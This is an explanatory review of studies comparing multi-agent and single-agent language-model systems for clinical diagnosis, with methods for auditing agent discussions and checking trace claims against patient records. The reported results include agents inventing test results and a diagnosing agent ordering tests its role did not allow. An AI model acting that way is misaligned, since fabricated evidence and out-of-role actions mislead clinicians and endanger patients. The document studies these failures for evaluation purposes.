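The largest published advantage for a team of agents comes from *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, the Mount Sinai experiment. The researchers gave language models batches of 5 to 80 unrelated tasks of three types: finding research abstracts, extracting details from a discharge note, and calculating a drug dose. In one design, a single agent received the whole batch and could use all the tools. In the other, an orchestrator sent each task to its own worker, which had one tool. The researchers tested both designs on the same four models, with ten batches for every combination of model, design and batch size. Software marked an answer correct only if it matched the expected text exactly.

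| | 5 tasks | 80 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, orchestrator and workers | 90.6% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy, one agent | 73.1% | 16.6% |
| Tokens, orchestrator and workers (GPT-4.1-mini) | 3,700 | 60,000 |
| Tokens, one agent (GPT-4.1-mini) | 25,000 | 3.9 million |

The accuracy figures pool all four models, whose results differed greatly. With GPT-4.1-mini, both designs scored 96% on five tasks, so the pooled gap at that size comes from the other three models. On 80 tasks, its workers still scored above 91%, while the single agent fell to 33.9%. Several large single-agent batches with Llama-2-70B and Qwen-3-8B produced no usable output, so part of the pooled gap may reflect failed runs rather than wrong answers.

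The token counts suggest that the single agent struggled because it had to reread a growing conversation. A language model normally rereads the whole conversation at every turn. If an agent works through a batch one task at a time, doubling the batch doubles both the number of turns and the average length of what it rereads, so the total number of tokens grows about fourfold. Going from 5 tasks to 80 would multiply the total by 256. GPT-4.1-mini's total rose 156-fold as a single agent but only 16-fold with workers, which matches the increase in tasks. At the largest batch size, the single agent used 65 times as many tokens as the workers, mostly because of rereading.

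Speed followed a similar pattern. With five tasks, GPT-4.1-mini took three times as long with an orchestrator as without one, because the extra calls add a fixed overhead. The orchestrator cut the time for 80 tasks to a little over a third of what it was without one.

Mount Sinai's press release, *Orchestrated Multi-Agent AI Systems Outperforms Single Agents in Health Care*, presents the result as a success for multi-agent systems. The researchers' explanation is narrower. They think each worker did well because its context, the text available to the model, held only one task. If so, a short program could get the same benefit without an orchestrator or a team by giving a single agent one task at a time and clearing its context after each.

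| Design | Context | Tools | In the main comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, whole batch | Shared by all tasks | All | Yes |
| One agent, one task at a time | Fresh for each task | All | No |
| Orchestrator and workers | Fresh for each task | One per worker | Yes |

The baseline in the middle row would show how much of the gain comes from separate contexts and how much from having the orchestrator choose the tool. If it scored 65% on 80 tasks, the whole gain would come from separate contexts. If it scored 40%, roughly half would.

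The experiment is also weak evidence about a team working on one patient. The 80 tasks were unrelated, so each worker lost nothing by not seeing the rest. The breathless man's notes, ECG and echocardiogram are relevant to one another, and they fit easily into one context. In AgentRx, a single Qwen agent with all the data predicted deaths in intensive care better than agents that each had one kind of data.

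### Three steps at 90% each

Dividing one patient's case creates a chain in which each agent depends on the one before. Suppose a system orders tests, interprets the results and makes a diagnosis, and each step is right for 90% of patients. If the errors are independent and no later step corrects them, all three steps are right for 73% of patients:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

Real errors are rarely independent, because a patient with confusing symptoms is hard to assess at every step and agents that share a model tend to make the same mistakes. The system would be right for 90% of patients if the three steps always failed on the same patients, and for 70% if no two of them ever failed on the same patient.

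Later agents can also correct earlier mistakes. If the diagnosing agent corrects half of them, the share of patients for whom it has sound information rises from 81% to 90.5%, and the system diagnoses 0.905 × 0.9, or about 81%, of patients correctly. Some uncorrected mistakes don't harm the diagnosis, such as the ECG agent's false report of atrial fibrillation in a man whose echocardiogram already showed heart failure.

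The calculation can also overestimate accuracy, because it assumes that each agent performs as well in the team as it did alone. An agent that correctly diagnoses 90% of patients using information it gathered itself may diagnose only 80% correctly when another agent selects the information. The system is then right for 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65%, of patients.

### The optimization paradox

*The Optimization Paradox*, a Stanford study, found a drop of this kind. It used the 2,400 abdominal cases compiled by Hager and colleagues. The researchers split the work into the same three steps: gathering information, interpreting laboratory values (as high, normal or low), and ranking the possible diagnoses. They set aside 20 cases for writing prompts, used half of the rest to choose components, and used the other half, 1,190 patients, for the final test. They tested eight models alone and 26 teams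 of three agents.

Eight of those teams used one model in every role, which allows a direct comparison with the same model working alone:

| Model | One agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 63.5% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.1% | 75.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.6% | 75.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.0% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.4% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 71.0% |
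| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.0% | 54.0% |

Four models did better as a team and four did worse. o3-mini gained the most, but its single agent had ordered almost no tests, and the researchers treated DeepSeek's steep drop as an outlier. For the other six models, the average difference is close to zero. The agents in each team had different roles but shared the same context, since each received the full conversation so far. This result fits the Mount Sinai researchers' explanation of their own gain, although the tasks are too different to confirm it.

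The study's headline comparison is more favorable to teams. The best team scored 77.4% and the best single agent 75.6%, a difference of 21 patients. But that team mixed two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, and it was the best of 26 teams, while the single agent was the best of eight. The top score in a larger group is more likely to be high by chance. The team made up entirely of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents was correct for only three more patients than Gemini 2.0 Flash alone.

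The researchers then built a "best of breed" team from the best performer at each step. GPT-4o gathered the information, GPT-4.1 interpreted the laboratory values and Gemini 2.0 Flash made the diagnosis. On the study's measures, this team was better than all the single agents at gathering and interpreting information. But its diagnostic accuracy was 67.7%, lower than all but one of the single agents and almost ten percentage points below the best team.

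The gap is far too large to be chance, as shown by the patients for whom only one of the two teams was right. The best team was right and the best-of-breed team wrong for 174 patients. Given the overall scores, the reverse must have happened for 58. Two equally good systems would have split those 232 patients about evenly. The researchers used McNemar's test, which works on this principle and suits any comparison of two systems on the same patients.

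The error analysis suggests that the handover between agents was a problem for the best-of-breed team. Its gathering agent stopped too early in 84 cases. Its diagnosing agent tried to order tests itself in 165 cases, which its role did not allow, and invented results in the same number of cases. The best team invented results in only five cases. Of the 174 cases that only the best team diagnosed correctly, 81 involved an invented result.

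The paper attributes the failure to poor compatibility between models with different communication styles. The detailed results also support a simpler explanation, which is that the researchers chose the wrong gathering agent. They ranked candidates by coverage of the recommended tests divided by the number of tests ordered, which favors agents that order few tests. To guard against this, they required coverage above 0.5. GPT-4o had 0.64 when it worked alone on the selection cases, but its coverage fell to 0.46 in the best-of-breed team, below that minimum. It ordered 1.7 laboratory tests per patient, compared with 4.3 for the gathering agent in the best team. Across all 34 systems, the ratio had essentially no correlation with diagnostic accuracy.

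Swapping one agent at a time helps to separate the two explanations. When Llama replaced GPT-4o as the gatherer, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash still in the other roles, accuracy rose from 67.7% to 72.8%. With Claude as the gatherer, it rose to 73.2%. All seven teams with GPT-4o as the gatherer scored between 67% and 72%. Compatibility still mattered somewhat. When GPT-4o remained the gatherer and Gemini was replaced as the diagnosing agent, accuracy rose to 70.6% with Claude and 71.9% with Llama, presumably because those models handled missing results better.

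The same confusion affects the paper's finding that teams of three different models did worse than other teams, with a median of 71.2% against 74.3% for teams that used one model throughout. Four of the six three-model teams used GPT-4o as the gatherer, and the other two scored 72.8% and 73.2%. A hospital that avoids mixing suppliers because of this study may be drawing the wrong lesson. It would do better to check that each component's score measures something the next component needs.

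Multiplying component scores would have been a poor substitute for testing the whole team. GPT-4.1's 85.4% for interpretation times Gemini's 78.0% for diagnosis gives 67%, almost exactly the observed result, but the match is a coincidence. Gemini scored 78.0% when it did all three steps itself, so that score already includes its own mistakes in gathering and interpretation, and the product counts interpretation errors twice.

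### Microsoft's simulated panel

Nori and colleagues tested the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), in which a single language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, one picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them, and one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. Another objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the last checks the panel's work for consistency. After each discussion, the panel asks the patient questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

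The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a game of sequential diagnosis. The player starts with two or three sentences about the patient. A "gatekeeper" model with the full case reveals a finding only when the player asks for it, and another model judges the final diagnosis. When a player requests a test that the article doesn't mention, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. Players can therefore get credit for good ideas that the real doctors didn't have, which the abdominal benchmark doesn't allow, but the made-up result comes from a model that has the correct diagnosis. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies flagged eight as potentially problematic and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

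In October 2026 Microsoft published a newer version of the study in *Science*, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese account of the paper, gives the results for GPT-5 with and without the panel. The table shows them beside the 2025 results for o3. The costs are estimates of US prices for the tests and visits and exclude computing.

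| Version | o3 (2025): accuracy | o3: cost per case | GPT-5 (2026): accuracy | GPT-5: cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 78.6% | $7,850 | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| Panel | 81.9% | $4,735 | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 | 80.9% | $2,241 |

The panel got about 10 more of the 304 cases right with o3 and 13 more with GPT-5. The gain with o3 was not statistically significant. Weaker models gained more, and the average gain across all the models in the 2025 study was 11 points. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), another Chinese report, likewise says that, according to the *Science* study's own data, much of the improvement in diagnosis came from better underlying models, with orchestration adding to it.

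The savings are much larger. The panel cut the estimated cost by 35% to 40%, and by about 70% when it had a budget, without losing accuracy. For example, one patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 suspected that an antibiotic was poisoning him, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked whether he had swallowed any sanitizer, confirmed it with a blood test and spent $795.

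It is less clear that the savings required a panel. In the 2025 baseline, the lone model was prompted to "ask for enough questions and tests to reach a diagnosis", with no mention of cost. The panel had one role for limiting costs and another for challenging the leading diagnosis. A fairer baseline would give one agent those instructions in a single prompt: keep three diagnoses in mind, look for contrary evidence, ask questions before ordering tests and prefer the cheaper test. It would also give the agent the same running total of costs as the budgeted panel. The published table doesn't show how much of the $3,000 saving would remain against this baseline.

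The best-known figure from 2025, 85.5%, also fails to meet the condition on computing, because it comes from running several panels independently and having another panel choose among their answers. A fair comparison would use several independent runs of o3 with the same final selection step, not a single run.

Most of the publicity concerned the comparison with doctors. In 2025 the researchers recruited 21 physicians in the United States and Britain, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists. On average they spent 12 minutes and an estimated $2,963 on each case, and they diagnosed 19.9% of cases correctly. They worked alone, without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, on cases that a family doctor would normally refer to a specialist. The researchers banned searching because the cases and their answers are online.

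The *Science* version relaxed one of these limits by letting some physicians consult references. They solved about 36% of the cases, at an average cost of $4,725, compared with about 22% for physicians without references. The study still had no specialists or teams of doctors.

The doctors' scores are mostly irrelevant to whether many agents do better than one. GPT-5 alone scored 43 points higher than the physicians who had references, and the panel added four points. A headline comparing an AI panel with doctors makes the panel seem responsible for what the model could do by itself.

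The journal version also tested the system on 325 emergency patients from MIMIC-IV. The system was right in about 80% of cases and physicians in about 47%. These patients are closer to ordinary practice than the journal's puzzles, which included nobody who was healthy or had a harmless complaint and so couldn't be used to measure false alarms. Nori and colleagues had acknowledged this weakness in 2025. Microsoft now plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to the system directly and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent assessments. The study will involve new patients, but at the same hospital that supplied the MIMIC-IV data.

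### When extra agents earn their cost

*Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a 2026 review, cites a benchmark in which general-purpose clinical agents made statistically insignificant accuracy gains of 0.5% to 8.9%, while using 10 to 100 times as many tokens and taking two to three times as long. But in the Stanford study, teams cost less to run than single agents in 77% of comparisons, and the Mount Sinai workers used far fewer tokens. Agents that split up the reading can save tokens, while agents that all read the same case and then discuss it use more.

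Even a hundredfold increase in computing costs may be small compared with the cost of care. Nori and colleagues put the computing cost of one case at about $0.15. If a team of agents costs 50 times as much and gets 2 more patients right in every 100, a hospital pays an extra $735 for those 100 patients, or about $370 for each additional correct diagnosis, which is less than many scans cost. This calculation assumes the gain is real, and a test on a few hundred cases usually can't distinguish a gain of 2 points from none. Whether or not the gain is real, the hospital has more components to validate, and must validate them again whenever a supplier changes one.

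The review argues that a team of agents is easiest to justify when no single validated model can read all the evidence, the next step depends on an earlier result, and a person can inspect the evidence the system produces. The breathless man's case meets all three conditions. Reading his ECG and echocardiogram takes specialised models, a low ejection fraction prompts a search for its cause, and a cardiologist can look at the tracing. HetMedAgent's gains from its two specialists support the argument for the first condition.

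The headache system shows that the list is incomplete. The description was short enough for one model to read, but dividing the red flags among agents with guidelines still helped most of the small models. Dividing the work can make up for a model's weakness, but the benefit may disappear with a better model. CAMP gained far less with GPT-5.4 than with Llama, and MAI-DxO also helped weak models most. A hospital that already runs a team of agents should therefore repeat the single-agent comparison whenever it upgrades the underlying model, using the new model for both the team and the single agent.

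## Auditing the discussion between agents

One reason to use a team of agents is that they can catch one another's mistakes. A clinician who reads that three specialist agents agree on a diagnosis will probably trust it more than one model's opinion. The final answer doesn't show whether the agents checked anything before they agreed, so an evaluator has to read the messages in the execution log.

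### Three specialists on one model

In one test case, a baby was well at birth but developed vomiting, seizures and jaundice after moving on to baby food. Agents in the roles of paediatrician, geneticist and neonatologist all diagnosed galactosaemia, an inability to process a sugar that comes from the lactose in milk. All three reasoned that baby food had introduced lactose into the diet, but the baby had already fed normally on milk since birth. The correct answer was an inherited intolerance of fructose, the sugar in fruit. The synthesis noted that the three specialists agreed, and kept the wrong diagnosis.

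All three agents ran on the same model, Qwen-3, so they were likely to share its mistakes. Suppose three agents each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, all three would be right on 51.2% of questions and all three wrong on 0.8%, so a unanimous answer would be right 98.5% of the time. If they always gave the same answer, unanimity would add nothing, and the figure would be 80%. If they give identical answers to half of the questions and answer the rest independently, a unanimous answer is right about 86% of the time:

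(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.512) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.52) = 0.656 / 0.76 ≈ 0.86

An evaluator can measure this overlap in errors only from the agents' first answers, because by the time they give later ones, each agent has seen what the others concluded. If two agents are each wrong on 20% of questions and their errors are independent, both would be wrong on 4%. If both are wrong on 15%, their agreement is little more evidence than one agent's answer.

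### From logs to a list of failures

To audit the discussion itself, the evaluator needs a list of things that go wrong and a reliable way to recognise them:

1. Save every message, together with the case material that each agent received at that point.
2. Have clinicians read a sample of logs and describe each failure in their own words, with the passage that shows it.
3. Merge the descriptions into a codebook, which defines each failure and gives examples that do and don't count.
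4. Have two people code a fresh set of logs without conferring. Calculate kappa for each failure, and rewrite any definition on which they often disagree.
5. Turn the definitions into instructions for a language model, and let this automated auditor code the remaining logs.
6. Have clinicians check a sample of the auditor's verdicts, including cases in which it found nothing wrong.

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) carried out the largest medical audit of this kind, MedAgentAudit, in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*. They collected 3,600 logs from six multi-agent architectures. Two, MedAgents and MDAgents, are role-playing systems from the early exam tests. In ColaCare, doctor agents review a lead agent's draft, and in MAC, a supervisor decides whether an open discussion has reached consensus. In HealthcareAgent, safety reviewers check a first analysis. In ReConcile,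 agents revise their answers after reading the others', then take a vote weighted by confidence.

The researchers departed from the procedure at the second step by having GPT-5.2, instead of clinicians, do the first reading of 720 logs. Two clinicians then consolidated its labels into ten types of failure. This saved a great deal of time, but the codebook started from problems identified by a language model. As a check, two clinicians independently coded 360 other logs and could write in any failure missing from the list, but they found none. Their agreement (kappa) averaged 0.76 and ranged from 0.65 to 0.88.

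The automated auditor, which ran on Gemini-3-Flash, then reviewed 14,400 cases from running the six architectures with four models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. Three datasets use text (licensing exams, research abstracts and hard specialist questions) and three use images (one of pathology, two of radiology). All the questions are multiple-choice, so the auditor checked the agents' claims against a short text or an image, never a full patient record. It read the discussion at fixed points and did not intervene.

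### Ten ways a discussion fails

| Phase | Failure | What happens | Share of audited cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the case | Unsupported observation | An agent reports a finding that contradicts the text or isn't in the image | 16.63% |
| | Neglected input | An agent ignores the image or evades the question | 4.59% |
| Discussion | Mismatched role | The team has an agent whose specialty doesn't suit the case | 22.71% |
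| | Generic specialist | An agent with a specialist title reasons as a non-specialist would | 42.73% |
| | Repetition | An agent adds nothing to earlier messages | 98.42% |
| | Unresolved conflict | An agent ignores contradictory claims about the same finding | 9.33% |
| Decision | Suppressed minority | The system rejects a correct minority view for a wrong majority one | 5.11% |
| | Authority bias | The system accepts a claim because of who made it or how expert it sounds | 28.76% |
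| | Neglected contradiction | The system reports agreement although the agents' reasons conflict | 5.48% |
| | Self-contradiction | The lead agent changes its conclusion between rounds without new information | 18.53% |

The number of audited cases varies by row because some systems cannot have certain failures. MDAgents, for example, gave most questions to a single agent, so those questions involved no discussion between agents, and ReConcile has no synthesis step that could suppress a minority view. The rate for suppressed minority views is based on 10,056 cases.

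In one of those cases, the question was whether a brain scan showed enlarged ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled spaces. In MedAgents, the radiology agent correctly said they were enlarged, but the cardiology and internal medicine agents said they looked normal. The lead agent noted the disagreement and acknowledged that imaging expertise was relevant, but chose "normal" because two of the three agents had. The MedGemma agents in AgentRx also nearly always settled on the majority's answer, although that study didn't measure how often the minority had been right.

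Telling the system to trust the radiologist would not solve the problem. In another case, about a pelvic scan, two specialists kept their answer in the second round, but the synthesis followed the agent labelled "Radiology". The auditor recorded this as authority bias. In both cases, the synthesis step settled a question about an image based on which agent had said what, when it needed to check the image itself. An evaluator should check the log to see whether the synthesis step received the image.

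The 5.11% rate may understate how often the system overrules correct minorities, because it counts all the cases in which the agents never disagreed. Suppose the agents are unanimous in 90 of 100 cases, and a correct minority faces a wrong majority in seven of the other ten. If the system overrules that minority in five of the seven, the rate is 5% of all cases but 71% of those with a correct minority. Zhu and colleagues don't report the second figure, which a hospital needs to judge whether dissent is useful.

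Their figures for later rounds also need care. Authority bias appeared in 35% of first-round syntheses and 69% of third-round ones, which they interpret as the bias strengthening. But there were 4,802 syntheses in the first round and only 96 in the third, since a discussion usually ends once the agents agree. The 96 probably came from unusually difficult cases. Comparing them with the first-round syntheses of the same cases would show whether the bias had grown.

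The multi-agent systems answered about as many questions correctly as a single model. Across all datasets and models, accuracy was 73.7% for the models working alone, between 73.3% and 74.3% for five of the six architectures, and 70.2% for the sixth, HealthcareAgent. Discussion sometimes made the answers worse. In one pathology case, an agent chose the right option but described a specimen label in the photograph as a surgical clamp. The other agents adopted the idea that the photograph showed an operation, and the team unanimously settled on a wrong answer.

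### When repeating a view is a failure

A repetition rate of 98.42% may reflect consistency rather than a fault, since an agent that was right the first time should keep its answer. The auditor's instructions partly allow for this. An agent can agree with another agent if it points to new evidence, confirms a particular sign in the image or identifies a gap in the argument, but it fails if it only restates the conclusion.

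Even so, agents sometimes have nothing to add. If three agents have recognised a harmless cyst from the same clear description, a fourth message saying so is redundant but does no damage. MedAgents and ColaCare ask every agent to comment on the draft even when all of them agree, which almost guarantees some redundant messages. The counting method also raises the figure, because a case counts as a failure if any agent repeats itself at any point, and the average case had more than three such points. The rate was 86.89% when counted by message.

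Repetition was also about as common on easy questions as on hard ones. It appeared in 99.0% of audited cases from the licensing exams, where the multi-agent systems answered about 89% of questions correctly, and in 98.5% of those from the hard specialist set, where they answered about 42% correctly. Repetition therefore can't help a clinician decide which answers to trust.

Auditors learn more by counting how many wrong first answers the discussion corrects and how many right ones it makes wrong, as with CAMP's arbitration. If the two numbers are equal, accuracy stays the same, even though the agents look open-minded because they change their answers.

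The repetition rate shows that a later agent's agreement is rarely an independent opinion. This matters when a vote or synthesis counts the repeated view as additional support.

### Checking the automated auditor

All of these rates depend on how a language model, the auditor, classified each step. To test the auditor, Zhu and colleagues drew 40 steps for each type of failure, 20 that it had flagged and 20 that it had cleared, for a total of 400. Three clinicians judged each step without seeing the auditor's classification, and their majority view became the reference standard.

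| | Clinicians found a failure | Clinicians found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor flagged a failure | 152 | 48 | 200 |
| Auditor found none | 6 | 194 | 200 |

The published sensitivity is 0.965 and the specificity is 0.808, averaged over the ten types of failure. Both figures depend on the mix of flagged and cleared steps in the sample, which the researchers fixed at half and half. In the audit itself, the auditor cleared far more cases than it flagged for most types, so missed failures affect the results much more than they do in the sample.

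The rows of the table don't have this problem, because the researchers sampled at random within each row. The auditor's precision, also called its positive predictive value, is 152/200, or 76%. The negative predictive value, the share of clear verdicts that they confirmed, is 194/200, or 97%. Applied to the 5.11% of cases with a suppressed minority, they give:

corrected rate = 0.0511 × 0.76 + 0.9489 × 0.03 ≈ 0.067

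Out of 1,000 cases, the auditor flags about 51, of which 39 are real failures. It misses about 28 failures among the other 949, so there are about 67 in total. By this estimate, it finds only 39 of 67 failures, a sensitivity of 58%.

This correction is rough because it pools ten types of failure that the auditor recognises with varying success. Using the 40 checks for each type separately gives different results:

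| Failure | Reported rate | Flags confirmed | Failures missed | Corrected with pooled values | Corrected with the type's own values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported observation | 16.63% | 13 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 15.1% | 19.1% |
| Repetition | 98.42% | 17 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 74.8% | 83.8% |
| Authority bias | 28.76% | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 24.0% | 18.7% |
| Suppressed minority | 5.11% | 14 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 6.7% | 3.6% |

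For suppressed minority opinions, correcting with values pooled across failure types raises the estimated rate, while using values for this type alone lowers it, and neither estimate is conclusive. Even if clinicians find no missed failures in 20 verdicts that reported no failure, the true miss rate could be as high as about 14%, which would put the corrected rate near 17%. For a rare failure, evaluators should therefore spend most of their checking time on verdicts that reported no failure. If clinicians checked 300 of these and found no missed failures, the miss rate would probably be below 1%.

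Another problem is that the clinicians judged single steps, whereas the reported rates count whole cases. The corrected rates for repetition are probably too low as a result, because a case counts if even one repetition in it is confirmed. The predictive values also apply only to the audit from which the sample came, so a hospital that runs the same auditor on another system with different failure rates needs a new sample.

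The clinicians did not always agree either. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, averaged 0.63 but was only 0.50 for suppressed minorities, 0.48 for authority bias and 0.41 for neglected contradictions. The two clinicians who coded whole logs had reached a kappa of 0.88 on suppressed minorities. They had experience in both medicine and AI, and may have understood the definition the same way.

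For multiple-choice questions, ordinary software could count the cases where a correct minority was suppressed exactly, by comparing the agents' recorded answers with the answer key. The language-model auditor's instructions refer it to the question, any image and the discussion, but not to an answer key, so it must decide for itself which side was right. Working alone, Gemini-3-Flash answered 66 of 100 questions correctly on the hard specialist set and 69 of 100 on one of the radiology sets, the two datasets with the highest reported rates of suppression.

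The auditor ran on Gemini-3-Flash, as did some of the agents it judged. On image questions, it reported unsupported observations in 8% of cases when the agents ran on Gemini-3-Flash, 15% with GPT-5.2 and 34% with GLM-4.6V. Working alone, all three models had answered between 81% and 83% of these questions correctly. Gemini may still describe images more accurately than the other two, because a model can pick the right option and misdescribe the picture. But the auditor may also miss some of the Gemini agents' errors because it misreads the images in the same way. Auditing a sample of the same logs with another supplier's model would help to separate the two explanations.

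### Failures in other kinds of discussion

A codebook reflects the systems its developers studied. MAST (2025), the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, is based on general-purpose systems doing work such as programming and mathematics. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorts 1,642 logs from seven frameworks into 14 types of failure, grouped under system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies MAST to its own agents, lists several failure types that MedAgentAudit lacks, including stopping too early, withholding information and failing to ask for clarification.

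These failures are hard to observe when every agent receives the full text of a multiple-choice question. They become important once agents order tests or hold different parts of a record, as when an ECG agent finds atrial fibrillation but never passes the finding to the other agents. MAST has no category for misreading a scan. An evaluator of a hospital system would benefit from starting with both lists while allowing for failures that appear on neither.

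The likely failures also depend on how the agents communicate. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases from a test on prediction markets. When agents criticised one another's estimates, they dropped a correct minority view. In a fixed sequence of agents, the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Agents that had to reach consensus drifted to a midpoint, a failure that matches no single MAST category well.

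*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) builds its taxonomy only from discussions that ended in a wrong answer. This finds communication failures efficiently but can't show which of them lead to errors. If agents ignore another agent's objection in 40% of failed discussions, an evaluator needs to know whether they do so in 10% or 40% of successful ones. MedAgentAudit covers both kinds of discussion, though its main rates combine them.

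Transcripts based on real clinical notes show how a rule for ending debate can hide dissent. Lee, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Automated Clinical Problem Detection from SOAP Notes*, used 420 hospital progress notes from the MIMIC-III database. They gave the agents only the patient's account and the measured findings, not the doctor's assessment or plan. They chose notes in which the account and findings didn't name the diagnosis, so the agents couldn't just look it up. A manager agent recruited five specialists, all running on Llama 3 70B, to decide whether the patient had heart failure, kidney injury or sepsis.

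The team generally did better than a single agent. In the transcripts, Lee and colleagues found that the agents raised and weighed conflicting evidence during debate but were occasionally prone to groupthink. The stopping rule could contribute to this, because debate ends when 80% of the agents agree, or four in a team of five. If the first independent answers split four to one, the system records a consensus before any agent has read the dissenter's reasons. An auditor should list these cases separately and check how often the dissenter was right.

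The same system shows why an auditor must save messages as agents send them. When a conversation fills 70% of the model's context limit, the software replaces the longest message with a summary. If a team can't agree after three rounds, the manager also summarises the team's final arguments before a new team starts. A summary may omit the laboratory value that a dissenting agent relied on. Without both the original and the summary, an auditor can't tell whether later agents rejected that evidence or never saw it.

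### Changing a message to test its effect

Auditors can count failures in logs, but to establish that a failure changed the answer, they have to alter the discussion and run it again. *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* did this with simulated consultations. Correct interventions improved accuracy by as much as 40%, while misleading ones reduced it by up to 6%. The doctor agents also showed habits seen in human doctors, such as settling on a diagnosis too early.

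The contrast between 40% and 6% doesn't mean agents are good at resisting bad advice. A correct hint can give away the answer, and an agent that was already wrong can't lose accuracy when a misleading hint moves it to another wrong diagnosis. It is better to report separately how often misleading advice overturns a correct diagnosis.

An evaluator can use the same method to test for authority bias and to check whether repeating a view gives it more weight. In the brain scan case, the evaluator could keep the three agents' messages but move the title "Radiology" to an agent that had called the ventricles normal. If swaps like this often change the conclusion, the titles are influencing it. To test the effect of repetition, the evaluator can add a reworded copy of one agent's message with no new evidence. As in the test with false ECG findings, the evaluator should compare the results with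 control runs, which here are reruns of the unaltered discussion.

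## Checking the evidence in a trace against the patient's record

An audit of the agents' messages can show that three agents agreed without checking anything, but an evaluator has to compare what they wrote with the clinical record to find out whether the patient has atrial fibrillation.

### Five steps from trace to record

Suppose the trace for the breathless man includes the sentence "Ten years of high blood pressure have weakened his heart, and his ejection fraction is 30%." It combines two facts that someone can look up with an opinion about what caused the heart failure. An evaluator who gives the whole sentence one mark can't record that the facts are right and the opinion is unproven. The check therefore works on single claims:

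1. Split the trace into claims that can each be right or wrong separately.
2. Link each claim to a passage, value or image in the record. Use the source that the system cites, and search for one if it cites none.
3. Label the claim as supported, contradicted, absent from the record, or an inference.
4. Check that the source already existed when the system made its recommendation.
5. Read the record for important findings that the agents left out.

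Software can do some of this checking. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests whether language models back up clinical statements with quotations. It checks first that each claim has a citation, then that the quotation appears word for word in the source, and finally that the quotation alone fully supports the claim. A text search can find a quotation, but it would also find "atrial fibrillation" in "no atrial fibrillation", so for the final check the study uses a language model that humans had validated. The study's sources are clinical guidelines, but the same order of checks suits patient notes.

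*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) includes instructions for a language model that labels claims by comparing them with a summary from the patient's clinician. The model must ignore medical plausibility, so it should label a likely finding "not addressed" rather than "supported" if the summary doesn't mention it. A change in certainty counts as a contradiction, such as when the cardiologist wrote "possible atrial fibrillation" and the trace has "atrial fibrillation". This is strict, but possible atrial fibrillation calls for another ECG, while definite atrial fibrillation may call for a blood thinner.

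Those instructions have no label for inferences. An evaluator needs one because no passage in the record can settle a claim such as "high blood pressure weakened his heart". A clinician has to judge whether the supported facts justify it. A claim that is absent from the record may still be true, since clinicians leave many things out.

An evaluator should check negative claims against the whole record, because an agent can support "no history of bleeding" by citing a note that doesn't mention bleeding even though another document describes a bleed. *VERGE* (2026), a system that extracts symptoms of early-onset colorectal cancer from clinical notes, searches the full note for contrary text before it accepts a negative claim. It also checks that any such text refers to this patient's current condition, because "mother had rectal bleeding" mentions the symptom but doesn't show that the patient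 has it.

### Ten claims about the breathless man

Suppose the system issued its recommendation at 14:10, and its trace contains ten claims. The evaluator is testing the system on the stored record, which also includes documents from later that day.

| Claim in the trace | Evidence in the record | Label |
|---|---|---|
| He has been breathless for two weeks | Emergency doctor's note, 13:20 | Supported |
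| The breathlessness gets worse when he lies down | Same note | Supported |
| He sleeps on three pillows | Same note | Supported |
| His ankles are swollen | Examination, 13:25 | Supported |
| He has had high blood pressure for ten years | Family doctor's letter | Supported |
| His ejection fraction is 30% | Echocardiogram report, 13:50 | Supported |
| His ECG shows atrial fibrillation | Cardiologist's reading: normal rhythm with frequent premature beats | Contradicted |
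| He has gained 4 kg in a month | No weights | Absent |
| His BNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, is high | Laboratory result, 15:30 | Supported, but too late |
| High blood pressure weakened his heart | Nothing that settles it | Inference |

Evidence precision is the share of factual claims that the record supports with a source available in time:

evidence precision = supported claims / factual claims = 6/9 ≈ 0.67

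The evaluator leaves the inference out of the calculation and reports the clinician's verdict on it separately. Without the time check, the BNP claim would count as supported and precision would rise to 7/9, or 0.78.

The time check applies to the evidence the system relied on, not to the evidence the evaluator uses. The cardiologist may have filed the ECG reading at 16:30, long after the recommendation. That reading can still show that the ECG claim was wrong, because the tracing already existed when the ECG agent read it.

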